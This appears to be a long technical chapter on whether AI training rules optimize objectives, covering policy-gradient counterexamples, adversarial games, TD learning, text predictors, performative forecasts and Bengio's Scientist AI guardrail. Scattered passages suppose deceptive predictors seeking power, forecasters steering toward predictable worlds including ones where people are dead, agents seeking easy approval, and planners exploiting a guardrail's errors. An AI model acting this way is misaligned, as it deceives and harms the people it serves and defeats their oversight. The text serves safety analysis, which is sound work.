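Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and a training rule moves them in the direction F = (F₁, F₂), which depends on their current values. If F is the gradient of some function J, then F₁ is the slope of J along a, and F₂ is its slope along b. For a smooth function, the order in which we take two derivatives makes no difference, so

∂F₁/∂b = ∂F₂/∂a

If a smooth rule fails to satisfy this equation at any point, it is not the gradient of any function in the area around that point. With more parameters, the equation must hold for every pair of them.

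The rule (b, a) passes the test because both derivatives are 1, and it is the gradient of the function ab. The rule (b, −a) fails because its derivatives are 1 and −1. Its arrows run in circles around the origin. If they were the gradient of some function, that function would increase all the way around a circle and still have to return to its starting value, which is impossible.

### A policy gradient that is not a gradient

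*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, by Chris Nota and Philip Thomas, proves that the common variant of the policy gradient, which leaves out the weight γᵗ, need not be the gradient of any objective. Thomas had asked in 2014 whether it was the gradient of some other objective. A revision in October 2026 corrected some of the mathematics but kept the main result and the original counterexamples.

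Their first counterexample has two states. In the first, action 1 leads to the second state and action 2 ends the episode. In the second, action 1 earns a reward of 1, action 2 earns nothing, and the episode ends either way. The agent chooses action 1 with probability σ(a) in the first state and σ(b) in the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. The reward comes one step late, so the expected discounted return is γσ(a)σ(b). If σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, the two updates are:

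| Update | Change to a | Change to b |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | γσ′(a)σ(b) | γσ(a)σ′(b) |
| Common variant | γσ′(a)σ(b) | σ(a)σ′(b) |

The cross-derivatives of the variant are γσ′(a)σ′(b) and σ′(a)σ′(b), which differ by

(1 − γ)σ′(a)σ′(b)

The sigmoid's slope is never zero, so the variant fails the test for all parameter values and every discount factor below 1. At a = b = 0 with γ = 0.9, the difference is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.00625.

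That is small, but it adds up around a loop. Suppose we raise the first probability from 1/4 to 3/4, do the same to the second, then lower the first back to 1/4, and finally lower the second. If the variant were the slope of a landscape, our height would rise by 0.1125, rise by 0.375, fall by 0.3375 and fall by 0.125. We would return to our starting point 0.025 higher, which is impossible because a landscape has only one height at each point.

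Nota and Thomas also showed that the asymmetry arises because the variant ignores how changing the policy changes how often the agent visits each state. In each state, the variant pushes towards a higher discounted return from that state onwards, with a weight that depends on how often the agent visits it. The variant is an exact gradient when γ = 1 or when every episode lasts only one step.

In the two-state example, the variant still raises both probabilities towards 1, the best policy, even though its update is not the gradient of any objective. The update is equivalent to gradient ascent on the discounted return, except that the learning rate for b is 1/γ times the rate for a, or about 11% higher when γ = 0.9. An update can therefore raise an objective at every step without being its gradient.

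### Training towards the worst policy

In the other main counterexample, training leads to a bad policy. The discount factor is 0, so only the next reward counts, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. Always choosing action 1 gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always choosing action 2 gives −1, 2 and −100. Action 1 is better at the first step and far better in total (99 against −99), so there seems to be no reason to prefer action 2.

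The variant gives the second decision as much weight as the first. The first contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The last reward contributes nothing, because it arrives after the decision that causes it. The sum, −2p(1 − p), is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so training drives p towards 0. In the limit, the policy has the lowest possible return, with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas assumed exact expected updates, so more data would not change this result. The exact gradient of the discounted return would include only the first decision's contribution and drive p towards 1.

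This is worse than ordinary short-sightedness. An agent with a low discount factor may take a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 much later, but that choice still maximizes the discounted return.

The cross-derivative test cannot detect the problem here, because a rule with only one parameter has no cross-derivatives. The variant is the gradient of 1 − 2p, the expected sum of the first two rewards without the last. We can infer little from the existence of an objective about whether training will end well, since training finds the best policy in the two-state example without following an objective and finds the worst policy here while following one.

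Nota and Thomas argue that their example is relevant to realistic agents, even though its agent behaves identically in every state. They say something similar happens whenever an agent cannot tell two states apart, or uses a neural network, whose parameters affect its behaviour in many states at once. They chose a discount factor of 0 for simplicity, and say that similar examples exist for values of 0.99 or higher if episodes are long.

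### The variant in practice

Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library. All eight algorithms leave out the outer discount weight, but only one of the papers pointed this out. The A3C and ACKTR papers wrongly presented the resulting update as the gradient of the expected discounted return. The SAC paper overstated the evidence that such updates maximize average reward instead. Nota and Thomas considered statements in three others misleading.

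The theorem doesn't apply directly to all eight algorithms, since several reuse old data or add other terms to the update. PPO, one of the most widely used, collects a batch of experience, holds that data and its value estimates fixed, and improves a score computed from them. That score is an objective with a gradient, but PPO replaces it with a new one when it collects the next batch. So although each round improves an objective, there may be no single objective that describes all the rounds.

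*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) describes what the variant optimizes as an open problem. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the variant as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is a natural reading when γ is close to 1.

The variant also has some guarantees. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, proved that its exact expected updates reach the best possible discounted return if the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state and every state has some chance of being the starting state. The example with the worst policy escapes this theorem because its states share a parameter. For other policies, Wang and colleagues bounded how far the variant's weights on states can be from the correct ones.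 In tasks that end, the total difference is at most

2 × (1 − γ) × (an upper limit on the average length of an episode)

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10 steps, the bound is 0.2. At 100 steps it is uninformative, because two sets of weights that each sum to 1 can never differ by more than 2 in total. The bound is therefore consistent with Nota and Thomas's claim that long episodes can cause problems even at high discount factors.

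Wang and colleagues trained neural networks on three small control tasks and found that the variant and the corrected update generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values, the variant sometimes learned faster. Earlier researchers had restored the missing weight in PPO and found that the uncorrected version did better on some tasks. One explanation is that the correct weight leaves the network with little to learn from late in an episode.

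Reinforcement learning on language models often avoids the problem, because developers can treat a whole answer as one action with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms of this kind, in their basic form, do follow an objective. The simplest, REINFORCE, raises the average over questions of p, the probability of answering a question correctly. Training only on the correct answers among a model's samples approximately raises the average of log p, and GRPO approximately raises the average of arcsin √p.

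These functions are all highest when every answer is correct, but they favour different questions during training. A small gain in p on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time counts as much as the same gain on a 50% question under REINFORCE, about 5 times as much under GRPO, and 50 times as much under the logarithm. Designers usually choose between such formulas to reduce noise in the updates, and perhaps don't notice that they are also choosing an objective.

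### Adversarial training

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Each network follows the gradient of its own loss, so the system seems to break down into objective-following parts. But *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the system as a whole has no single objective, and that neither network's loss is a useful guide to image quality.

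They use a very small game to show what can go wrong. One player chooses x to make xy as low as possible, and the other chooses y to make −xy as low as possible. Neither can gain by moving alone from the equilibrium at (0, 0). If both take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, the update is

x ← x − 0.1y
y ← y + 0.1x

The direction of this update, (−y, x), fails the cross-derivative test because its cross-derivatives, −1 and 1, are not equal. With infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium forever. With steps of 0.1, they spiral outwards, because each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √1.01. If they start at (1, 0), they are about 1.64 away after 100 steps. The two losses always sum to zero, so adding them does not produce a common objective.

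Players with opposed interests can still jointly follow a single objective. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one player chooses x to minimize x² + y² and the other chooses y to minimize −(x² + y²). The losses sum to zero, as in the game xy, but the players' joint updates are exactly gradient descent on x² − y². The slope each player follows depends only on its own position, whereas in the game xy it depends only on the other player's.

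More generally, the matrix of derivatives of the players' updates splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, and most games have both. If only the symmetric part is present, the players' joint updates are gradient descent on a single function. If only the antisymmetric part is present, the game has a conserved quantity, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, and following the gradients can lead the players in circles.

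Knowing each player's objective is therefore not enough to predict what training will do. In the game xy, the same two objectives can lead to a spiral, an orbit or convergence, depending on how the updates are combined. If the second player waits to see the first player's move before making its own, the players orbit the equilibrium, and their distance from it stays within 3% of its starting value. Letcher and colleagues proposed a correction that, in this game, points straight at the equilibrium. If the correction is as large as the gradient, 100 steps bring the distance down to about 0.00005. In a harder test, where a generator had to learn a distribution with 16 clusters, ordinary simultaneous descent failed completely and the corrected version converged quickly.

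Debate is also a zero-sum game between two learners. Its safety case requires training to come close to an equilibrium, but updating each debater along its own gradient does not by itself ensure that.

### Convergence without a gradient

Reinforcement learning has long used a rule that is not generally a gradient and still has good guarantees. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of each state, meaning the discounted return that the agent can expect from there. In the simplest version with linear features, each state s has a fixed list of numbers φ(s) that describe it, and the estimate is a weighted sum, V(s) = θ·φ(s). When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the weights change by

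θ ← θ + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]φ(s)

The expression in brackets is the gap between a target, r + γV(s′), and the current estimate. The rule looks like a gradient step to reduce the squared gap, but it treats the target as fixed even though the target depends on the same weights as the estimate.

*A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Bhandari, Russo and Singal, 2018) notes that this rule typically fails the cross-derivative test. For example, an agent might walk around three rooms in a fixed circuit and keep a separate estimate for each room. The rule moves room 1's estimate towards a target based on room 2's estimate, and room 2's estimate towards a target based on room 3's. With γ = 0.9, raising room 2's estimate by 1 raises the average update for room 1 by 0.3, but the update for room 2 does not depend on room 1's estimate.

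The rule nevertheless converges if the features are linear and the data come from the policy under evaluation, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved under standard conditions on the environment and the step sizes. Replacing estimates by their targets shrinks the differences between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ, so there is one set of weights, θ*, at which the average update is zero. Bhandari and colleagues put a number on how strongly the average update points there:

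(θ* − θ)·(average update) ≥ (1 − γ) × (mean squared difference between the predictions of θ and θ*)

With small enough steps, the average update therefore always brings the weights closer to θ*. The final error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error that the features allow, or 2.3 times for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 times for γ = 0.99. If the features can express the true values, the final error is zero. In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) found a function whose gradient is so closely related to the update that proofs about gradient descent apply with almost no changes.

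Temporal-difference learning may still have an objective, that of reducing the distance to θ*. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that any rule that steadily lowers some loss L can, for small enough steps, take the form −M⁻¹∇L. The matrix M stretches the parameter space and so changes which direction is steepest. A rule can therefore fail the cross-derivative test and still be a kind of gradient descent.

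This theorem resembles the argument that every policy maximizes something, because its proof builds M from the update that M is supposed to explain. The informative part is the condition that some loss steadily falls. Temporal-difference learning meets this condition in a useful way, because θ* solves an equation in the rewards, transitions and features that we can write down before training. The game xy with infinitely small steps cannot meet it for any fixed loss, because the players keep returning to their starting point, where the loss must have its original value.

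The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any way of sampling states other than the policy's own long-run frequencies, there is an environment and a set of linear features for which the estimates diverge. They also give an example of divergence with a nonlinear model, which they admit is somewhat contrived. Many current agents combine neural networks with old data, so the theorem does not cover them, even if they work well in practice.

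### What a missing objective implies

A training rule that follows no objective can still produce a system that has one. The agent in the two-state example ends up choosing action 1 almost every time, and we can predict its behaviour almost perfectly by assuming that it maximizes the reward. Conversely, even if a training rule followed an exact gradient, that would not show that the trained agent pursues the reward, as CoinRun illustrated. We therefore have to study the trained system itself, as well as its training rule, to find out what it pursues.

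If a training rule follows the gradient of a function J in small enough steps, J keeps rising until its slope is zero, so training cannot go in circles. Without such a function, a developer loses this argument and needs another reason to expect a good result, such as a convergence proof like those for temporal-difference learning, or direct measurements of the return. The reward curve is still worth watching, but the rule itself may make it fall, even with perfect data.

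Some safety proposals might even benefit from a rule that is not a gradient. Christiano's agents are supposed to seek a high rating for each action, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0. In the two-state example, the variant then becomes (0, σ(a)σ′(b)). It trains the agent to act well in the second state but not to get there, even though the only reward is there. The gradient of the total reward would also train it to get there. An overseer who fears that agents will steer towards situations where approval is easy to get should therefore prefer the variant. At a = b = 0, the variant's cross-derivatives differ by 0.0625, ten times as much as with γ = 0.9, so it is not the gradient of approval or of any other function. Each step still raises the total reward, but only by improving what the agent does in the second state. An argument that this agent is safe would have to rest on the fact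 that the update doesn't train it to reach that state.

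## Language models trained only to predict text

The first stage of a language model's training follows an objective that engineers can write down exactly. This stage produces a predictor, a model that has learned only to assign probabilities to data, here the next piece of a text. Developers usually train the model further with rewards before releasing it, which changes its behaviour. But most current systems are built on the plain predictor, and its training doesn't reward it for making anything happen.

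### Matching probabilities

A program splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61 nats. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the training text.

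Suppose token i follows some context with frequency qᵢ, and the model gives it probability pᵢ. The expected loss, known as the cross-entropy, is

−Σ qᵢ log pᵢ = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) measures how unpredictable the next token is, and the model cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest only when the model's forecast p matches the true frequencies q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

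For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the expected losses are:

| Predicted chance of heads | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.765 |
| 99% | 1.389 |
| 100% | infinite |

The ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 70%, so a program that samples from it writes "tails" 30% of the time. A system rewarded for each correct guess should instead always guess heads, which would be right 70% of the time. Guesses sampled from the ideal predictor are right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A user can have the program always take the most likely token, but the training loss does not depend on how the user chooses to use the probabilities.

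The predictor maximizes its expected score, by its own estimates, only in a trivial sense. The same is true of every forecaster who reports their estimates honestly, even one who wrongly thinks a coin lands heads 5% of the time.

Next-token training avoids one problem of the policy gradient variant. The text is fixed before training starts, so the average loss is an ordinary function of the parameters and has a gradient to follow.

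### Predictors as simulators

To write a text, a program samples a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Some alignment researchers call a model used this way a simulator. They see the trained network as a rule for how a text develops, much as the laws of physics are a rule for how the world develops. The same rule can produce a character who plans a robbery and a detective who tries to prevent it, and the network has neither character's goal. The prediction orthogonality thesis is the claim that a good enough predictor can, in principle, produce agents that pursue any goal, well or badly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how people might use such models safely, accepts this thesis.

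The argument that the network lacks goals of its own starts from how training works. During training, the model assigns probabilities to existing text instead of writing its own, so its output never affects what it has to predict next. An agent that wanted to predict accurately might steer conversations towards dull, repetitive text, but training never reinforces such steering. The generator in an adversarial network, by contrast, determines what its images contain. If hands are hard to draw, it can do well by producing images that leave them out of view, whereas a predictor must assign probabilities to whatever the data contain.

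The training data are also poorly suited to teaching a model to pursue any one goal. The people who wrote the text wanted incompatible things and often pursued them badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a date stamp, have little to do with anyone's goals.

Critics object that the word "simulator" suggests the wrong mechanism, because lowering the loss can require solving problems that no author solved. For example, a web page might give a hash, which is a string computed from a password in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, and then the password itself. The page's author already knew the password, but a predictor would have to work it out from the hash, so imitating the author's thinking would not help. Defenders answer that the network simulates how texts develop and need not retrace the events behind them. This answer preserves the analogy with physics, but we can then infer less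 from the analogy about what the network computes.

A language model can also learn to prepare for predictions beyond the next token. Its calculations at later positions use the results of earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier calculations partly to reduce the loss on later tokens. The training text is fixed, however, so the model cannot learn to make later tokens easier to predict by changing the text.

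A low loss does not rule out goals either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists many things that a capable language model might be internally, including a collection of rules of thumb or a predictive model of the world. It might also be an agent that pursues a stand-in for accurate prediction, such as grammatical sentences, one that cares about its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive one that predicts well because it wants power. All of these could give the same probabilities on the training text but different ones elsewhere, just as the two goals that fitted CoinRun's default levels led to different behavior on other levels. An agent that cared about long-run accuracy might accept a worse prediction now to get easier questions later.

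*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that training is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, because prediction is a simple objective to learn, and that tools for inspecting networks might address the remaining risk. The simplicity argument gives some reason to doubt that training would produce an agent with elaborate hidden aims, but less reason to doubt that it would produce one that wants long-run accuracy, since that aim is almost as short to state as prediction itself.

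### What a prompt asks for

Even a network with no goals can write something dangerous if its prompt makes a dangerous author likely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares the training text to the output of a camera pointed at the world. A prompt tells the model what the camera has shown so far, and the model continues with what would probably come next, which may not be what the user hoped for. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 answered that there is unfortunately no single solution. When the title also called the text a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction that promised one. (This version of GPT-3.5 had already had some further training, so it was not a pure predictor.)

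Asking a text predictor for better work changes who the likely author is. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human masters, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose a predictor gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will solve alignment this year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a deceptive AI will publish a convincing fake solution. If a prompt presents a finished solution, the predictor should rate the AI ten times as likely as people to have written it, although both were improbable beforehand. This can cause harm even if the predictor is not superintelligent, just as a person doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence would give bad advice.

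*Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore recommends asking only for work that people could plausibly have done, and never for more than the model can produce. A prompt could also describe a world in which AI progress has stalled, perhaps because a disaster destroyed the chip factories. These measures lower the risk but cannot remove it, because a prompt only supplies evidence. If the model already assigns some probability to a hidden superintelligence, that evidence can reduce the probability but not bring it to zero.

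The loss also doesn't determine what the model should do with prompts unlike anything in its data. If a prompt is a news article dated 2050, the right continuation might be a real forecast of 2050 or the kind of text that people today write when they pretend to be in 2050. All the training text comes from the past, so it is consistent with both. When researchers asked a version of GPT-3.5 to judge newspaper excerpts, it often called those dated after 2022 inauthentic, but not consistently. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. The ideal forecast is unique only for contexts that the data cover well, and otherwise depends on how the network happens to generalize.

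Even a model that predicts text perfectly is predicting what people write, which may be false. If a myth appears in print more often than its correction, the model must give the myth a higher probability to minimize its loss. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth and proposes consistency across contexts as the criterion instead. In its procedure, a model answers from several perspectives and keeps what the answers have in common. This should help with errors specific to one community, but it will not remove an error that all the perspectives share.

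### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes a forecast does not affect the outcome. That assumption holds while a language model trains on old text, but it can fail once people read and act on its predictions.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm, and a run happens with probability 0.1. If it is any higher, they panic, and the probability is 0.9. A forecast of 10% is accurate, and so is a forecast of 90%. Both have the same expected loss:

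−0.1 log 0.1 − 0.9 log 0.9 ≈ 0.325 nats

The two forecasts therefore have the same expected loss, although the difference between them would matter a great deal to depositors. They tie only because the numbers are symmetric. If panic led to a run with probability 0.95, the accurate forecast of 95% would have an expected loss of only 0.199. A system that minimized its expected loss and took its own influence into account would then forecast the run, because panic would be more predictable than calm.

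In this example the best forecasts are at least accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that usually they are not. In their version of the bank run, the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast p:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate at 10%, 60% and 90%, but other forecasts score better:

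| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

Exaggerating the danger makes a run more likely, and the gain in certainty outweighs the loss in accuracy. The best forecast overall is about 97%, so this formula breaks the tie in favour of the panic.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper score has this defect in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome zero probability. With only two outcomes, a specially designed score can make the error as small as we like, but accuracy then matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small.

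A learner does reach accurate forecasts if each update treats the chance of a run as fixed and moves the forecast towards it, ignoring the forecast's own influence. Temporal-difference learning treats its target as fixed in the same way. In the smooth example, suppose each new forecast equals the chance of a run that followed the last one. A first forecast of 50% then leads to 47.6% and eventually to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% leads to 71.8% and eventually to 90%. A learner that starts at 97% also moves to 90%, even though its expected loss rises. The starting point determines which accurate forecast the learner reaches, and so whether the bank is likely to survive.

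A language model's forecasts never influenced the existing text it was trained on, so training rewards it neither for using its influence nor for ignoring it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats the model's resulting behaviour as a question of generalization, and warns about models that look for forecasts that will come true. Such a model would tend to favour predictable worlds, which could include worlds where people are dead, since living people are harder to predict. In the extreme case, the model treats the text it is predicting as its own output. Every forecast is then accurate, and any forecast made with complete certainty has zero loss.

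One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Users could commit to deciding at random whether to look at it, then have the model predict what happens if they don't. This removes the forecast's direct influence, but other AI systems might work out what the model would have predicted and act on it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore favors prompts that describe worlds without powerful AI, though these have the problem that a prompt can only supply evidence.

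### Splitting a predictor into sub-agents

A predictor that is not a single maximizer might still be a coalition of several. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a theory of such coalitions. Each sub-agent i is a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as possible next tokens, and its utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). Given weights βᵢ that add up to 1, there are two standard ways to combine the members:

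Logarithmic pooling: P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Linear pooling: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Logarithmic pooling suits neural networks because their last layer typically adds up scores and then exponentiates them, which amounts to multiplying probabilities.

A member benefits from the coalition if its average utility is higher when outcomes follow the pool P than when they follow its own Pᵢ. With two outcomes, let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the first outcome and x the pool's probability. The member's gain is

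(x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

A member thus gains only if the pool assigns a higher probability than the member does to the outcome the member gives more probability. The pooled probability of two members always lies between their own probabilities, so no choice of weights lets one gain without the other losing. For example, if two members with equal weights assign an outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, their logarithmic pool is 0.786, and the first gains 0.075 nats while the second loses 0.250. If the members give more probability to opposite outcomes, both lose.

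Linear pooling, which averages the members' distributions, fails with any number of outcomes. The pool is at least as uncertain as its members are on average, and a member's utility falls further if its distribution differs from the pool's. The weighted average of the members' gains therefore cannot be positive.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. The following example uses the construction in Lee and colleagues' proof, with equal weights:

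| | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Second member | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% |

Each member gives very low probability to the other's second choice, so the logarithmic pool puts most of its probability on tea. Each member gains 0.129 nats from logarithmic pooling but would lose 0.228 nats from linear pooling.

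We can learn from these theorems which coalitions are possible, but not which one makes up a particular model. Lee and colleagues proved that any distribution without zero probabilities can be split into as many different sub-agents as we like. For example, an equally weighted logarithmic pool of two members that assign heads 80% and 20% gives a fair coin, and so does a pool of members at 90% and 10%. Requiring every member to benefit rules out some splits but leaves infinitely many. In the tea example, we can shift the two members slightly in opposite directions so that the pool stays the same and both still gain. Even when a member gains from a coalition, one of its own sub-members may lose.

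The choice of utility is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that training maximizes the expected log-probability of the data, but training does this by changing the model's probabilities while the data stay the same. Their measure of benefit holds a member's probabilities constant and changes the outcomes, which is a different problem. For the 70/30 coin, the utility is −0.357 for heads and −1.204 for tails, so an agent maximizing it would make the coin land heads every time if it could, whereas the ideal predictor writes "tails" 30% of the time.

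To make the 70/30 mixture the agent's best choice, we would have to add a bonus for uncertainty equal to the entropy of the outcomes. The member's total utility under a pool P would then be

(average of log Pᵢ under P) + H(P) = −KL(P‖Pᵢ)

This is highest when P equals Pᵢ, so no member could gain from joining a coalition. The gains in the tea example come entirely from the pool's lower entropy, which outweighs the members' disagreement with the pool. The possibility theorem therefore concerns sub-agents that prefer the world to be more certain than their own behaviour would make it.

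The objective log Pᵢ is trivial because it is computed from the sub-agent's own behaviour. Lee and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their predictions come true. The theory fits a text-writing program better than a weather forecaster, who can give a storm a 90% chance without wanting one. Lee and colleagues present their results as a theoretical baseline and do not claim that the sub-agents correspond to parts that could be found in a network.

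The same caution applies to their account of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful makes a hostile character easier to bring out. They proved that if a helpful sub-agent gains enough weight while the pool hardly changes, and no sub-agent that pulls the same way loses weight, then an opposing one must gain weight to cancel the helpful sub-agent's extra influence. The theorem does not establish whether a real model contains two such sub-agents.

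### Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a predictor designed to have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this "Scientist AI". It argued that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that a system can be intelligent with no goals and little means to act. It also acknowledged that agentic behaviour might still arise in subtle ways. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such behaviour is unlikely to arise.

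Their design first changes the data. An ordinary language model learns to write what people write, and Bengio and colleagues fear that it also picks up human drives such as self-preservation. In the new design, most text enters the data as a record that somebody said something. "The bank is sound" becomes "On 3 May, the bank's director said that the bank is sound". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements count as facts. This separates how likely people are to write a claim from how likely the claim is to be true, so the model can treat it as certain that the director called the bank sound while giving a low probability to the bank being sound.

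The Predictor is then trained to estimate the probability of any statement given the data and some context, as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. It can answer immediately or average over explanations generated by a second component, the Explainer. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the probability of some specified harm. If the increase is above a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

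Training has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning updates depend only on the fixed data and the prior, and developers never select Predictors based on what happened after deployment. This prevents any version of the Predictor from gaining an advantage in training by influencing the world.

Bengio and colleagues proved an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause the specified harm even with the guardrail in place. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many related questions in a coordinated way. Such patterns should be rare among the networks that training could produce, and training does not directly favor them. As a rough illustration, if thirty independent errors all had to be underestimates of harm, and each had a 50% chance of being one, the probability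 would be about one in a billion.

But one network's errors are not independent. A single misunderstanding of how banks fail could lower its estimates on all thirty questions at once. The theorem allows for this by assuming a limit on how far training concentrates on dangerous Predictors by accident. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that concentration to be small, but the proof cannot show that it is small for a real network, and much of the safety case depends on its being small.

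They also state other limits. They list requirements for the program that converts text into records of who said what, but do not provide one. The bound measures harm by what the data give reason to expect, so it does not cover dangers that the data do not reveal. It also does not cover uncoordinated honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

The design only partly resolves the bank-run problem. Training gives the Predictor no incentive to cause a panic, but 10% and 90% are still both accurate forecasts. The guardrail could withhold the 90% forecast, because it treats publishing a forecast as an action with consequences. The people who decided that a bank run counts as harm and set the threshold would then determine which forecast is published.

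*AI Safety* (2026) presents the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the consequences, and independent checks and controls would add protection. The bound applies only to the Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues say that people could use it inside an agentic system. If that system searches for profitable plans, it can exploit the Predictor's errors, much as the profit maximizer in Holtman's advertising system exploits gaps in the legal filter. This can happen even if neither the agent nor the Predictor is deceptive.

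## Language models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

Most AI assistants and agents start as text predictors, which developers then train further with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the result. Both methods score the model's own writing, which makes the model a more obvious candidate for a reward maximizer than the plain predictor.

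### A reward with a penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, because training on reward alone can make a model exploit flaws in the reward or write strangely. For a single prompt, let qᵢ be the probability that the original model gives to answer i, pᵢ the new probability and rᵢ the reward. The penalized score is

Σ pᵢrᵢ − b·KL(p‖q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and b sets the strength of the penalty. To find the probabilities that maximize it, define

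pᵢ* = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = b log(pᵢ*/qᵢ) + b log Z, and substituting this for the reward turns the penalized score into

b log Z − b·KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*. Therefore p* is the only optimum, and each of its probabilities is proportional to the old probability times exp(r/b).

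Suppose there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Old probability | New, b = 1 | New, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 with the strong penalty and to 1.98 with the weak one. The divergence from the original model is 0.30 nats with the strong penalty and 2.18 nats with the weak one.

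### Bayesian updating or maximization

The same formula is Bayes' rule, with the old probabilities as the prior and the reward as evidence. To see this, we can imagine an editor who accepts each answer with probability exp((r − 2)/b). With b = 1, that is 14% for A, 37% for B and 100% for C. If we sample answers from the original model and keep only those the editor accepts, the accepted answers have exactly the new probabilities in the table. On this reading, the fine-tuned model still predicts text, but text that the editor would accept, and fine-tuning conditions the model roughly as a prompt conditions a simulator.

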